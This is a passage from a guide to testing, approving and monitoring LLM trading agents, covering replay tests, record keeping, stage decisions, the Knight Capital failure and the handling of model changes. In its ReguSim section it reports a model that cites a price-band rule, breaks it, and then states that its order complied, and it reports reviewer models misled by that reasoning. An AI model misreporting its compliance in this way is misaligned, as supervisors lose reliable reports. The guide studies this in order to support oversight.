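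Khatchadourian tested repeatability in 2,957 runs on two invented office tasks, reviewing suspicious transactions and handling errors in financial data. Models hosted by vendors gave the same decision in all three attempts on 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper, which covered more than 4,700 runs on three tasks and found that frontier models were 50% to 96% repeatable. Khatchadourian has since dropped the third task, which involved portfolios, because its totals and labels were inconsistent.

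These percentages depend on the number of attempts. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three attempts will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight will all agree in only 43%. An auditor should therefore compare two agents' percentages only if both agents had the same number of attempts.

An agent can also reach the same decision through different steps. On the data-error task, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each attempted the cases three times. On average, 94% to 95% of attempts gave the most common decision for the case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common path when the comparison included the tools' inputs and results.

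Some of these differences are harmless, but others change the information the agent has. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three attempts. But one attempt worded a search differently and found no history, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases. An auditor who compared only the decisions or the names of the tools would have missed this.

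Repeated runs can also agree perfectly when their logs are incomplete. In another test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs. The repeated runs still agreed perfectly, because each record lacked the same call. A check for required tools found the deletion in 24 of the runs, and comparison with a second record, made as each tool finished, found it in all 48.

None of these tasks involved trading, but Barton and colleagues found similar instability in models' trading choices. The supervisor should therefore expect that some of the invented agent's decisions will not repeat.

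### When a decision does not repeat

If a replay produces a different decision, the auditor should first check that it used the same system and inputs as the original run. The vendor may have changed the model since the original trade. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) found that new releases from model providers altered past financial decisions.

If everything matches, the auditor can replay the decision many times and see how much the results vary. Suppose the invented agent buys in 14 of 20 replays and holds in the other six. The original purchase was a normal result for this system, and the auditor can check whether the written strategy allows both choices. If the agent never buys in 20 replays, the chance of a purchase under those conditions is at most about 14%, at 95% confidence. The original decision may have been unusual, or the log may be missing something that influenced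 it.

Replays can also test what caused a decision. The auditor could run the agent 20 times with the note from day 19 and 20 times without it. If the agent bought 14 times with the note and 3 times without it, the note very probably influenced the purchase. This is much better evidence than the agent's own explanation, and the test works even if the agent doesn't make the same decision in every run.

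The parts of the system that follow fixed rules should repeat exactly when replayed. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests these parts separately in an agent that bets on real events. A language model estimates the probability of each event, and fixed code decides whether to bet and how much. The study applied five sets of betting rules to the same saved forecasts and market prices. Results ranged from a loss of 55.5% of the money staked to a gain of 15.9%. The forecasts could not have caused these differences because they were the same each time, but the sample was too small to show which rules are best.

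An auditor can run the language model's saved reply through the approved code for order sizes, limits and permissions. If the result differs from the order in the log, randomness in the model can't be the reason. This only works if the firm saved the original reply, because it may not be able to generate it again.

### What to keep, and for how long

Records are useful only if they are kept until someone needs them and can't be changed without detection. Ren and colleagues describe how existing rules address this. Under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, American brokers that keep electronic records must either use storage that allows no changes or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate the original of any record that is altered or deleted. In the EU, RTS 6 requires firms to keep records of their algorithmic trading. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to produce automatic logs, which must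 be kept for at least six months, but algorithmic trading is not currently classed as high-risk.

Six months would be too short for the invented agent in any case. Its paper trading and pilot last 60 trading days each, so together they would take about 24 weeks even with no gap between them. By the time the supervisor considered full live trading, the firm would be about to delete the first paper-trading logs. RTS 6 also requires a yearly validation, so a firm should keep the logs at least until that is complete, and longer if its other record-keeping duties require it.

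According to Ren and colleagues, neither the SEC rule nor the AI Act settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved memory and reasoning as records. The SEC rule covers a broker's books, which may not include an agent's internal workings.

There is a strong case for keeping prompts and memory, because they determine much of the agent's behavior, as written code does in a conventional algorithm, and nobody can reconstruct or replay a decision without them. But complete records can be large and may contain confidential information. Some vendors supply only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a stored explanation could mislead a later reader who treats it as fact.

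Until regulators decide, a sensible policy is to keep the prompts, retrieved memory and model replies for as long as the records of the orders they led to, and to label the reasoning as the agent's own account. Neither the agent nor its developers should be able to edit the stored copies, and a hash chain with its latest hash stored elsewhere can reveal changes. Ren and colleagues count any record as self-reporting if the agent can rewrite it, however detailed it is. If the firm can't keep something, such as reasoning the vendor withholds, it should list this as a known gap in the evidence pack.

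## Deciding whether to advance

At the end of a stage, the supervisor receives the evidence pack, which contains the criteria, results, manifest, logs and known gaps. It helps to go through the pack in a fixed order. A supervisor who sees an impressive profit first may read everything else more generously, so returns come late in the procedure:

1. Check that the pack is complete.
2. Confirm that it describes the version proposed for release.
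3. Verify a sample of the results from raw records.
4. Apply the conditions that must all hold.
5. Weigh the remaining evidence.
6. Hear the independent reviewer.
7. Decide "advance" or "do not advance".
8. Sign the decision record.

A failure in any of the first four steps normally means the system does not advance. The supervisor should still finish the checks, or the developers may fix one problem, repeat a 60-day test and only then learn of another.

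### Checking the pack

The criteria sheet also serves as a checklist, because each criterion names its source of evidence. Naja and colleagues also advise asking for a list of every agent that ran, the rules for leaving any out, and a log of outages and configuration changes. Without the list, a supervisor can't tell whether the developers tested one agent or picked the best of ten.

A log can pass its hash check and still be incomplete. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, crashed the database of a system that decides which actions AI agents may take. The database was set to confirm entries before saving them to disk. Over five runs, it lost seven decisions that the agents' software had already received, but every hash chain passed verification. Staff should therefore compare the number of log entries with an independent count, such as one from the broker's order file.

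To confirm the version, staff check that three hashes match: the manifest hash the supervisor signed before the test, the hash attached to the results, and the hash of the files proposed for release.

Someone other than the developers should choose the sample, mostly at random but with some orders from unusual days. Ren and colleagues suggest a demanding standard, under which an auditor with only the records should be able to reproduce a sampled decision, or explain why the replay differs, without consulting the agent's own account. Some firms in the FCA review already made a similar check, re-examining a random sample of the market abuse alerts that staff had closed.

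A random sample of 30 records has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong record if 10% of all records are wrong, but only a 7% chance if 0.25% are. Sampling can therefore show whether the reported results come from the records, but staff need a full reconciliation to find rare errors.

### Missing evidence and waivers

It is reasonable to treat a missing result as a failure. If it counted as neutral, developers would benefit from leaving out bad results. Results also tend to be missing when something has gone wrong. For example, a crash that causes a duplicate order may also stop the log. Suppose one agent in ten has breached a limit, and logs are missing for 20% of those agents but only 2% of the others. An agent with a missing log then has a 53% chance of having breached a limit.

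*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which describes release checks for AI systems that answer questions from stored documents, uses a principle called "no implicit pass", under which missing evidence can lead to a result of "not evaluable" or to manual review, but never directly to release. *AgentStripes* (2026), a method for grading AI agents, distinguishes evidence the assessor couldn't obtain from evidence absent from the release, and counts only the second as failing. In both cases the trading agent should stay at its current stage, but the remedy differs. The assessor may only need access to a file, whereas a test that nobody ran has to be run.

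*AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for AI agents, is more lenient. It sends inconclusive results to a person, who may accept them, because blocking every uncertain release could halt a software team's work. That makes sense for an update the team can reverse in minutes. The case for leniency is weaker for a trading agent, because it can wait at its current stage.

A waiver is a recorded decision to advance an agent that has not met a condition. It is legitimate when other evidence shows what the condition was meant to test, or when the condition turns out not to apply. For example, a waiver would be legitimate if the broker lost its time stamps for one of ten kill switch drills, but network records that the developers can't edit showed that the last cancellation was confirmed in under a second. A waiver is not legitimate if it would excuse a breach of the law or a failure that nobody can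 explain, because even a small unexplained failure may be the first sign of a large one.

The waiver should record:

- the condition and the actual result;
- the evidence that takes its place, or the reason the condition doesn't apply;
- the remaining risk and any tighter limit that contains it;
- who requested the waiver, who approved it and who objected;
- the date or event that ends it.

The tighter limits must apply from the first trade. Accepting a promise to find the missing logs later would amount to provisional approval. If a firm keeps waiving the same condition, the condition is probably wrong, and the firm should amend it before the next test.

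### Hard conditions and total scores

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence for high-risk AI systems. An assessor would first check that the required evidence is present, then score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. In high-risk uses, every score must reach its threshold. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach that threshold. Saparning allows a weighted total of the scores only for low-risk administrative uses.

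The proposal is untested. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected harm, yet the rule approves systems with high scores, so a firm would have to reverse that scale. But the central idea, that strength in one area can't make up for a dangerous weakness in another, suits trading agents well.

Suppose an agent scores 98 for fidelity, 97 for conduct, 96 for records and 99 for financial results, but only 20 for operation because its kill switch often fails. Whether it advances depends on how the firm combines the scores.

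| Method | Result | Decision with a pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 82 | Advance |
| Geometric mean (here, the fifth root of the scores multiplied together) | 71 | Advance |
| Lowest score | 20 | Do not advance |

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses a geometric mean in a readiness index for AI agents, because a low score reduces it more than it would an ordinary average. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the company behind the index, acknowledges that high scores can still partly offset a low one. The index therefore also has "hard blocks" that prevent approval whatever the total.

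Pass rates have the same weakness. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses a rule that approves an agent if it passes at least 95% of its simulated tests and refers it to a person if it passes 80% to 95%. An agent that passed 99 of 100 tests would qualify for approval even if the one it failed was the kill switch drill.

Each hard condition also gives a good agent another chance to fail through bad luck. If a good agent has an independent 3% chance of failing each condition, it has an 86% chance of passing them all when there are five, and a 54% chance when there are 20. A firm should reserve hard conditions for failures it could not accept, and weigh everything else.

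### ReguSim

A supervisor may want a language model to help review the pack. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models obey trading rules, detect market manipulation and review another model's orders.

In the trading test, each model started with $100,000 of simulated cash and made 30 decisions over ten days. The researchers added a price rise of about 15% on day 4 and a similar fall on day 7. They also varied the market's rules, the model's objective and whether they instructed it to be conservative or aggressive. Software rejected any order that broke a rule or that the account couldn't support.

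It rejected an average of 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed too few sessions for a comparable figure. Astra's rate was low partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of sessions, and each of those counted as having no rejections.

A model could cite a rule and still break it. An older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that a share price had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with the rules.

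In the surveillance test, four language models judged whether each of 900 marked records in invented trading data was part of a manipulative pattern. Luo and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of alerts that were correct with the share of manipulative records found. The models scored between 60.6% and 70.9%, and a detector with fixed rules scored 70.0%. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored 89.2%, but it had trained on 900 labelled examples, while the language models received none.

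These scores come from data with neutral account names. When the names hinted at each trader's role, the models scored 8 to 18 percentage points higher. Real manipulators don't label their accounts, so a firm testing a surveillance model should remove such clues.

The third test is the most relevant to a stage decision. The models reviewed 256 orders that DeepSeek V4 Pro had placed earlier, half of which the software had rejected. In the first version, the models saw the rules, the account and the order. The second version added the trader's reasoning and its statement about compliance, the third added an instruction to check specific facts, and the fourth replaced that instruction with the software's actual decision. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted a rejected order.

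| Reviewer | Rules, account and order | Trader's reasoning added | Reasoning and checking instruction | Reasoning and software's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 6.25% | 14.84% | 1.56% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

Fable's errors rose from 8 of 128 orders to 19 when it saw the reasoning, then fell to 2 with the checking instruction. Both changes were too large to attribute to chance. Fable accepted all 128 valid orders in these three versions, so it had not simply become stricter.

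Every version of the prompt warned the reviewer not to treat the trader's reasoning as authoritative, but this general warning did not prevent the increase in Fable's errors. The much more specific checking instruction told the reviewer to compare the order with the available cash, holdings, same-day purchases and each applicable limit, check every factual claim in the reasoning, and cite the relevant data.

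For the other three models, the effects of the reasoning and the checking instruction were too small or uncertain to establish. A firm would have to repeat the test on its own reviewer. No version of the test gave the checking instruction without the reasoning, so the study can't show whether a reviewer who checks carefully would do even better without the reasoning.

All the wrongly accepted orders had failed checks on cash, holdings or borrowing. Ordinary software can do these checks exactly, so a firm has little reason to use a language model for them.

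### How people respond to explanations

An explanation can also make people more willing to accept a recommendation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict incomes or school results with the help of an AI. Written explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people reject wrong advice, which they overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

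These experiments tested ordinary participants, and a supervisor can be expected to know more about the subject. Expertise helps, but it doesn't remove automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. A series of accurate evidence packs could similarly lead a supervisor to trust the next one too readily.

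Experts seem to benefit most from AI reasoning they can check one step at a time. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists were 12.2 percentage points more accurate with step-by-step AI reasoning than without AI. The AI's own diagnoses were also slightly better in that format, which may explain part of the gain. Radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases when the AI listed possible diagnoses, compared with 25% to 31% when it gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

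Automation bias is not universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not, and the evidence was weaker where experts did their usual work. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both West Point participants and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A supervisor with the same tendency would keep good trading agents from advancing.

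Having a person involved is a poor safeguard on its own. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that hiring and lending professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2,784-person experiment in which participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra work. An evidence pack should therefore link each result directly to its raw records.

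Routine human approval does not reliably stop unsafe actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people approved or refused actions proposed by AI agents. They approved 55.0% of unsafe actions when shown a short prompt, 32.5% with a full log and 24.2% when the screen also explained the consequences, although the drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance. Of the 290 incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people may keep approving actions more out of fatigue and pressure to deliver than out of trust.

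Stage decisions are much less frequent, so fatigue should matter less, but a trading desk waiting to launch can apply a lot of pressure. The independent reviewer can counter this by writing an opinion from the rules and raw records before reading the developers' case. The reviewer then checks that case claim by claim, as Fable's checking instruction required, and notes anything that changed the opinion. The supervisor should hear from the reviewer directly and record any disagreement.

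The review that decides whether a system advances can easily lose its independence. Nandi and colleagues note that FINRA's guidance suggests testing by people independent of the code's development, and acknowledge that their own evaluation had no such testing. A reviewer who helped design the tests also lacks independence.

### Letting software decide

Software can apply most hard conditions faster and more consistently than a person, who may get tired or be persuaded to make an exception. These are good reasons to automate the checks. Whether software should also decide if a trading system advances is a harder question, and *AllPath* provides some evidence on it.

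AllPath's LLM agent reviews its trading each night and proposes changes to its own strategies. For two and a half weeks, its operator had to approve every proposal from these reviews. For the next five weeks, software applied any proposal that passed its checks. The operator had taken a median of 8.8 hours to decide, and the software took about two minutes.

The software's checks rejected none of these proposals in either period. The operator rejected two of the first six, although both met every formal requirement. The agent had proposed buying after a price rise, but the operator believed that semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait. After the switch, software applied 56 changes, and the operator removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, typically about eight days afterwards. These decisions don't prove that the operator's judgement was better, since the paper does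 not report returns. The operator is also one of the paper's authors.

The stronger argument against automated decisions comes from faults that nobody had written a check for. All four of AllPath's live strategies once spent days in "draft" status with their stop-losses switched off, while every screen showed them as normal. In another incident, the system recorded orders as submitted even though the broker's reply contained no order number. The operator found both problems by hand.

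Automating the stage decision has little benefit, since it saves only a few hours after a 60-day test. RTS 6 also requires a designated person to authorise deployment. A sensible compromise is to let software block an agent from advancing but leave approval to a person. If a block looks mistaken, staff can investigate the check that caused it, and the supervisor can correct the error or consider a waiver.

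### The decision on the invented agent

The invented agent meets three of its five conditions. The broker's record shows no limit breaches, the kill switch drill took 0.8 seconds against a limit of 2 seconds, and the largest drawdown was 3% against a limit of 5%. The agent fails the other two conditions because six orders have no match in the broker's record and the prompt file stopped matching the manifest on day 41.

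The changed prompt also weakens the results that passed. The edited version ran for the last 20 days, so the signed version has only 40 days of evidence and 1,600 orders. By the rule of three, no breaches in 1,600 orders is compatible with up to about 19 breaches a year, compared with 12.6 if all 2,400 orders had come from one version. For the edited version, with only 800 orders, the figure is about 38. The 3% drawdown is within the limit for both versions, but neither ran for the full 60 days.

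A total score would have hidden the two failed conditions. The signed version ran on 67% of the days, and 99.75% of the orders matched. If the three conditions that passed each score 100%, the average across all five is 93%.

Under the criteria sheet, which was written in advance, a changed file means restarting the 60 days. Nobody has explained the six orders, and someone was able to change the agent during a controlled test. The developers' best option would be to restore the original prompt and ask for a waiver of the missing 20 days. They could argue that the edit changed only a couple of words and that six orders in 2,400 is a tiny fraction, but either problem could recur with real money.

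If the agent's volatility is 10% and its Sharpe ratio of 1.5 is genuine, another 60 days of paper trading would cost only about $3,600 in forgone profit before commission. Much of that apparent profit may be luck. The decision is "do not advance", and the supervisor signs this one-page record. All details in it are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Advance from paper trading to a $100,000 pilot |
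| **Decision** | **Do not advance** |
| Version signed for the test | Manifest a91f6d02: days 1–40, 1,600 orders |
| Other version found | Manifest 08c5f3b1: days 41–60, 800 orders |
| Fidelity | Fail: prompt file changed on day 41 |
| Operation | Pass: kill switch took 0.8 seconds |
| Conduct and limits | Pass: no breaches in the broker's record; 1,600 orders on the signed version allow about 19 a year |
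| Records | Fail: six unmatched orders, cause unknown |
| Financial results | Pass: 3% drawdown |
| Returns and blocked orders | Not decisive: neither can offset a failed condition |
| Known gap | No hash for the vendor's language model |
| Waivers | None |
| Independent reviewer | Agrees with the decision; written opinion attached |
| Next step | Repeat paper trading from day 1 after meeting the conditions below |
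| Signatures | Supervisor and independent reviewer, with the date, time and hash of the evidence pack |

The developers may start a new trial when they have met these conditions:

1. Staff have found the cause of all six unmatched orders, corrected it and deliberately recreated the original fault to show that the correction works.
2. Staff have established who changed the prompt and how, and have removed the developers' ability to edit files on the test server.
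3. The developers have chosen one prompt, and the supervisor has signed a new manifest and a newly dated criteria sheet.
4. The software refuses to trade if any file differs from the manifest.

The new trial must run for 60 trading days and meet all five conditions, including a fresh kill switch drill. None of the earlier days count towards the 60. The next evidence pack must include this record, so that whoever reviews it knows the trial is the agent's second attempt.

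## Releasing the approved version, watching it and deciding again

Approval to advance covers one version of an agent, but staff still have to install that version on the machines that trade. Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, got this step wrong on 1 August 2012. The account below comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

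### One server in eight

The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for retail investors' orders, and Knight had written new code so that its customers could take part. The code went into a router that split each parent order into child orders and sent them to trading venues. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on.

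Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg.

From 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

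At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted the shares already traded.

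In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. The trades also moved prices for other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%. The SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and how it developed and released software.

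The table pairs each failure with a check that would probably have caught it or limited the damage. Several of the checks come from the SEC's findings.

| Failure at Knight | Check in a release procedure |
|---|---|
| Power Peg stayed on live servers for nine years | Delete unused code, or retest it whenever related code changes |
| The new code reused an old flag | Search all installed software for other uses of the flag |
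| A technician missed one server | A second person compares every server with the manifest |
| Staff ignored 97 error emails | Send new errors to the person watching the release, who must explain them before trading starts |
| The router sent far more orders than customers had placed | Compare orders leaving the router with orders entering it, and stop automatically if they don't match |
| The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit that blocked nothing | Test that each limit stops orders |
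| Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading | Stop first, then investigate |

Installing the code in phases gave Knight little protection. The exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August, so the servers probably received no orders with the reused flag before then. A phased release produces useful evidence only if the new code is already processing the live orders it was written for.

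Returning to the previous version made the problem worse. While the router was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The old version had been harmless when orders did not carry the flag, but incoming orders now did, so they activated Power Peg on those seven servers too.

### Before the first real order

The invented agent could start its pilot only after a new 60-day trial had met all five conditions. Staff would then take these steps before it sent a real order:

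1. **Compare every machine with the manifest.** This includes standby servers, which may take over without warning. Staff should look for extra files as well as missing ones, because Knight's eighth server lacked the new code and still had the old.
2. **Confirm the approved limits on the live connection.** A script can send an order for $2,100, just over the limit of $2,000. If the control fails, the order will do little harm.
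3. **Repeat the kill switch drill** with a small real order.
4. **Prepare a way back.** In later releases, staff should test the previous version with current data, settings and positions. A first pilot has no earlier live version, so the fallback is a person who can sell the holdings by hand.
5. **Name the people** who will watch the agent, who may stop it and who may restart it.

The agent should keep the approved limits even if it does well at first. Raising its order limit to $5,000 after a profitable week would amount to a new stage decision based on five days of evidence.

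Article 16 of RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor live trading in real time. ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of its traders, and doubts that IT staff have enough authority to challenge a trader. Firms must also periodically test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

People need suitable tools to monitor an agent. Senior staff at Knight saw the unwanted positions growing soon after the market opened, but their screen did not show the limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. A better screen would put each position next to its limit and show when the data last changed.

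Anyone assigned to watch the agent should be able to stop it without asking permission. Restarting it should require the supervisor's approval, because by then the firm has time to look at the evidence.

### Triggers for pausing and going back

A trigger is a condition, fixed before release, that requires staff to act. According to ESMA, a monitoring alert may lead a firm to stop an algorithm in only one instrument or market, stop it completely or use the kill switch. The table shows possible triggers for the invented pilot, with invented thresholds.

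| Trigger | Immediate response | When the agent returns to paper trading |
|---|---|---|
| A running file differs from the manifest | Stop new orders | If the changed version has already traded |
| An order over a limit reaches the market | Use the kill switch | In every case |
| The agent's records and the broker's disagree | Stop new orders in the affected share | If the cause is still unknown after two trading days |
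| The vendor's model appears to have changed | Stop new orders and replay stored decisions | If the decisions differ by more than their usual variation |
| The agent loses $1,000 in a day | Stop new purchases | If total losses reach $5,000 |
| Costs average more than 0.07% an order over 200 orders | Pause at the end of the day | If staff can't reduce the costs |

The last trigger uses the agent's break-even cost. If slippage has a standard deviation of 0.1% across orders, the average over 200 orders (five days of trading) has a standard error of about 0.007%. An average cost of 0.09% would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, unless slippage on orders from the same day tends to rise and fall together.

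Pausing needs much less evidence than advancing. Let *q* be the probability that the agent has a fault, *D* the damage the fault would do before the next review and *C* the profit lost by pausing a sound agent. On average, pausing pays when

*qD* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which is the same as *q* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

If the invented agent's volatility is 10% and its Sharpe ratio of 1.5 is genuine, a one-day pause costs about $60. If a fault could cost $1,000 that day, staff should pause the agent when the chance of one exceeds about 6%. The formula has the same form as the one for advancing. An agent should trade only while the firm has good evidence that it is sound, so modest doubt is enough reason to pause it.

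Diagnosis can also take too long. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, in which the best method found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. If staff wait to understand a fault before pausing the system, the fault will often do more damage in the meantime.

But triggers can also be too sensitive. If staff run ten independent checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, they will have at least one false alarm on nearly 10% of days, or about two trading days a month. They may start to ignore the alarms, much as Knight's staff ignored their emails. A pause can also do harm if it removes a market maker's quotes or leaves positions unmanaged.

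Losses are a good reason to stop trading but weak evidence of a fault. A sound agent with 10% volatility could easily reach the $5,000 threshold during a 60-day pilot. The threshold reflects how much the firm is willing to lose, so it should apply even if staff find nothing wrong. Statistical tests of profit make poor triggers if staff repeat them as results arrive. Barton and colleagues saw one p-value go from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as they kept checking it.

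Before a restart, staff should check whether other systems have the same weakness. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill, and on Monday morning it sent out quotes based on that data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC criticised the firm for not considering more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

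### What counts as a material change

Developers will want to improve an agent once it is live, but Article 11 of RTS 6 requires a designated person to review any material change to the production environment first. The depth of the review must match the size of the change. The firm must also have procedures for telling the traders in charge, compliance staff and risk staff about changes to how its systems work.

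Under Article 5(7), as published by the FCA, the firm must keep records showing when a material change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. The daily hash check on the invented agent would have supplied only part of this record. It showed when the prompt file changed, and comparing the copies showed what had changed, but neither showed who made the edit or who, if anyone, approved it.

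ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Because of the word "may", a firm can't exempt a change just by predicting that it will have no effect. The table pairs ESMA's six types of material change, which ESMA does not present as a complete list, with equivalents for an LLM agent.

| ESMA's type of change | ESMA's examples | Possible equivalent in an LLM agent |
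|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | New wording in the prompt |
| Execution behaviour | Order types, splitting or routing of orders | A tool that lets the agent send a new type of order |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Permission to trade a 21st share |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill switch logic or alert triggers | A higher daily loss stop |
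| External dependencies | New suppliers or data feeds | A new model version or news source |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining a machine-learning component | Further training of the model and, arguably, growth in its memory |

Small changes can add up to a large one without triggering a retest. Suppose a firm retests its agent only after a change that raises the average order size by more than 5%. If developers raise it by 3% a month, no single change will require a test, but after a year the average order will be 43% larger. ESMA warns firms about this. Firms can avoid the problem by comparing each new version with the last one they fully tested, instead of with the version it replaces.

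Firms also need to find changes that staff have wrongly classed as minor. The FCA found that some firms had a process for this, and that many trained staff continuously on their material change policy. Most of the ten firms had documented a definition of material change, but some had not documented it clearly.

### New prompts, new tools and growing memory

Staff can test a prompt edit by replaying stored decisions with the old and new versions. Because an LLM agent may decide differently each time it sees the same input, they first need to run the old version twice. Suppose those two runs disagree on 10 of 100 stored decisions. If the new version disagrees with the old one on 12, the edit may have had no effect, but 30 disagreements would almost certainly mean it had one. Barton and colleagues saw the need for such a baseline when agents with identical prompt templates produced results about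 $3,500 apart.

A new tool requires a broader test because it changes what the agent can do. Even a tool that only reads company reports adds a new way for false information to reach the agent. A tool that cancels orders could interfere with the exit orders that protect the agent's positions. Staff should repeat the conduct and fault tests as well as the replays.

Memory is harder to classify because it changes during normal use. The agent could hardly trade if every new note counted as a material change, but if none did, it could gradually adopt a strategy that nobody had approved. A reasonable compromise is to approve rules for memory, such as what the agent may store, how much and for how long, and to test the accumulated contents on a schedule. In each test, staff can replay the same decisions with the current memory, the memory from the last full test and an empty one.

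Automatic tidying does not reliably limit the size of an agent's memory. In one of the two fleets that Barton and colleagues studied, 66% of 77,269 memory operations were attempts to condense a file, and 40% of those attempts made the file longer. Agents that wrote to memory more often also tended to earn less, but this does not show that memory caused the losses, since agents that were already doing badly might have written more notes.

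### Pinning the model or retesting on a schedule

A firm can ask its vendor for a fixed, dated version of a model, which is known as pinning. It can also use an alias, a name that points to whichever version the vendor currently prefers. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 24 November 2026 the company moved the alias "chat-latest" to a new version, and that it will keep updating the alias regularly. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. A trading agent built on this alias could switch models from one day to the next without any change to the firm's own files.

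Pinning lets a firm combine evidence from different weeks, because the results come from the same model. If behaviour changes, staff can concentrate their search for the cause on the prompt, the memory, the data and the market. These are strong reasons to pin the model during a trial or a pilot.

However, customers cannot easily confirm that a pinned model has stayed the same. In the monitoring study by Chauvin and colleagues, the rate of suspected changes ranged by hosting company from about 0.8 a year per model at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. At those rates, the chance of a change during a 60-day pilot would be about 17% at Chutes and 41% at Fireworks, although the Fireworks figure is based on only nine changes. Chauvin and colleagues also mention three incidents in 2025 when altered standing instructions reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees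 for two of them and a faulty update for the third.

Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. It will shut down the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, about 340 trading days later. A fair test of the invented agent's profits would take about twice as long.

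Six months have about 126 trading days. A replacement that needed 60 days of paper trading and a 60-day pilot would finish with about a week to spare, and one failed trial would take far longer than that. With three months' notice, the firm could complete only the paper trading. The firm should therefore start testing a likely replacement before the vendor announces a retirement date, and keep a plan for closing the agent's positions if no replacement passes.

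Scheduled retesting is useful because an agent's behaviour can change even when nobody has reported a change. If a silent change is equally likely on any day, a quarterly test would find it after about 31 trading days on average, or around 1,260 orders from the invented agent. A weekly test would find it after about 100 orders. But frequent full tests are expensive, and each one can produce a false alarm.

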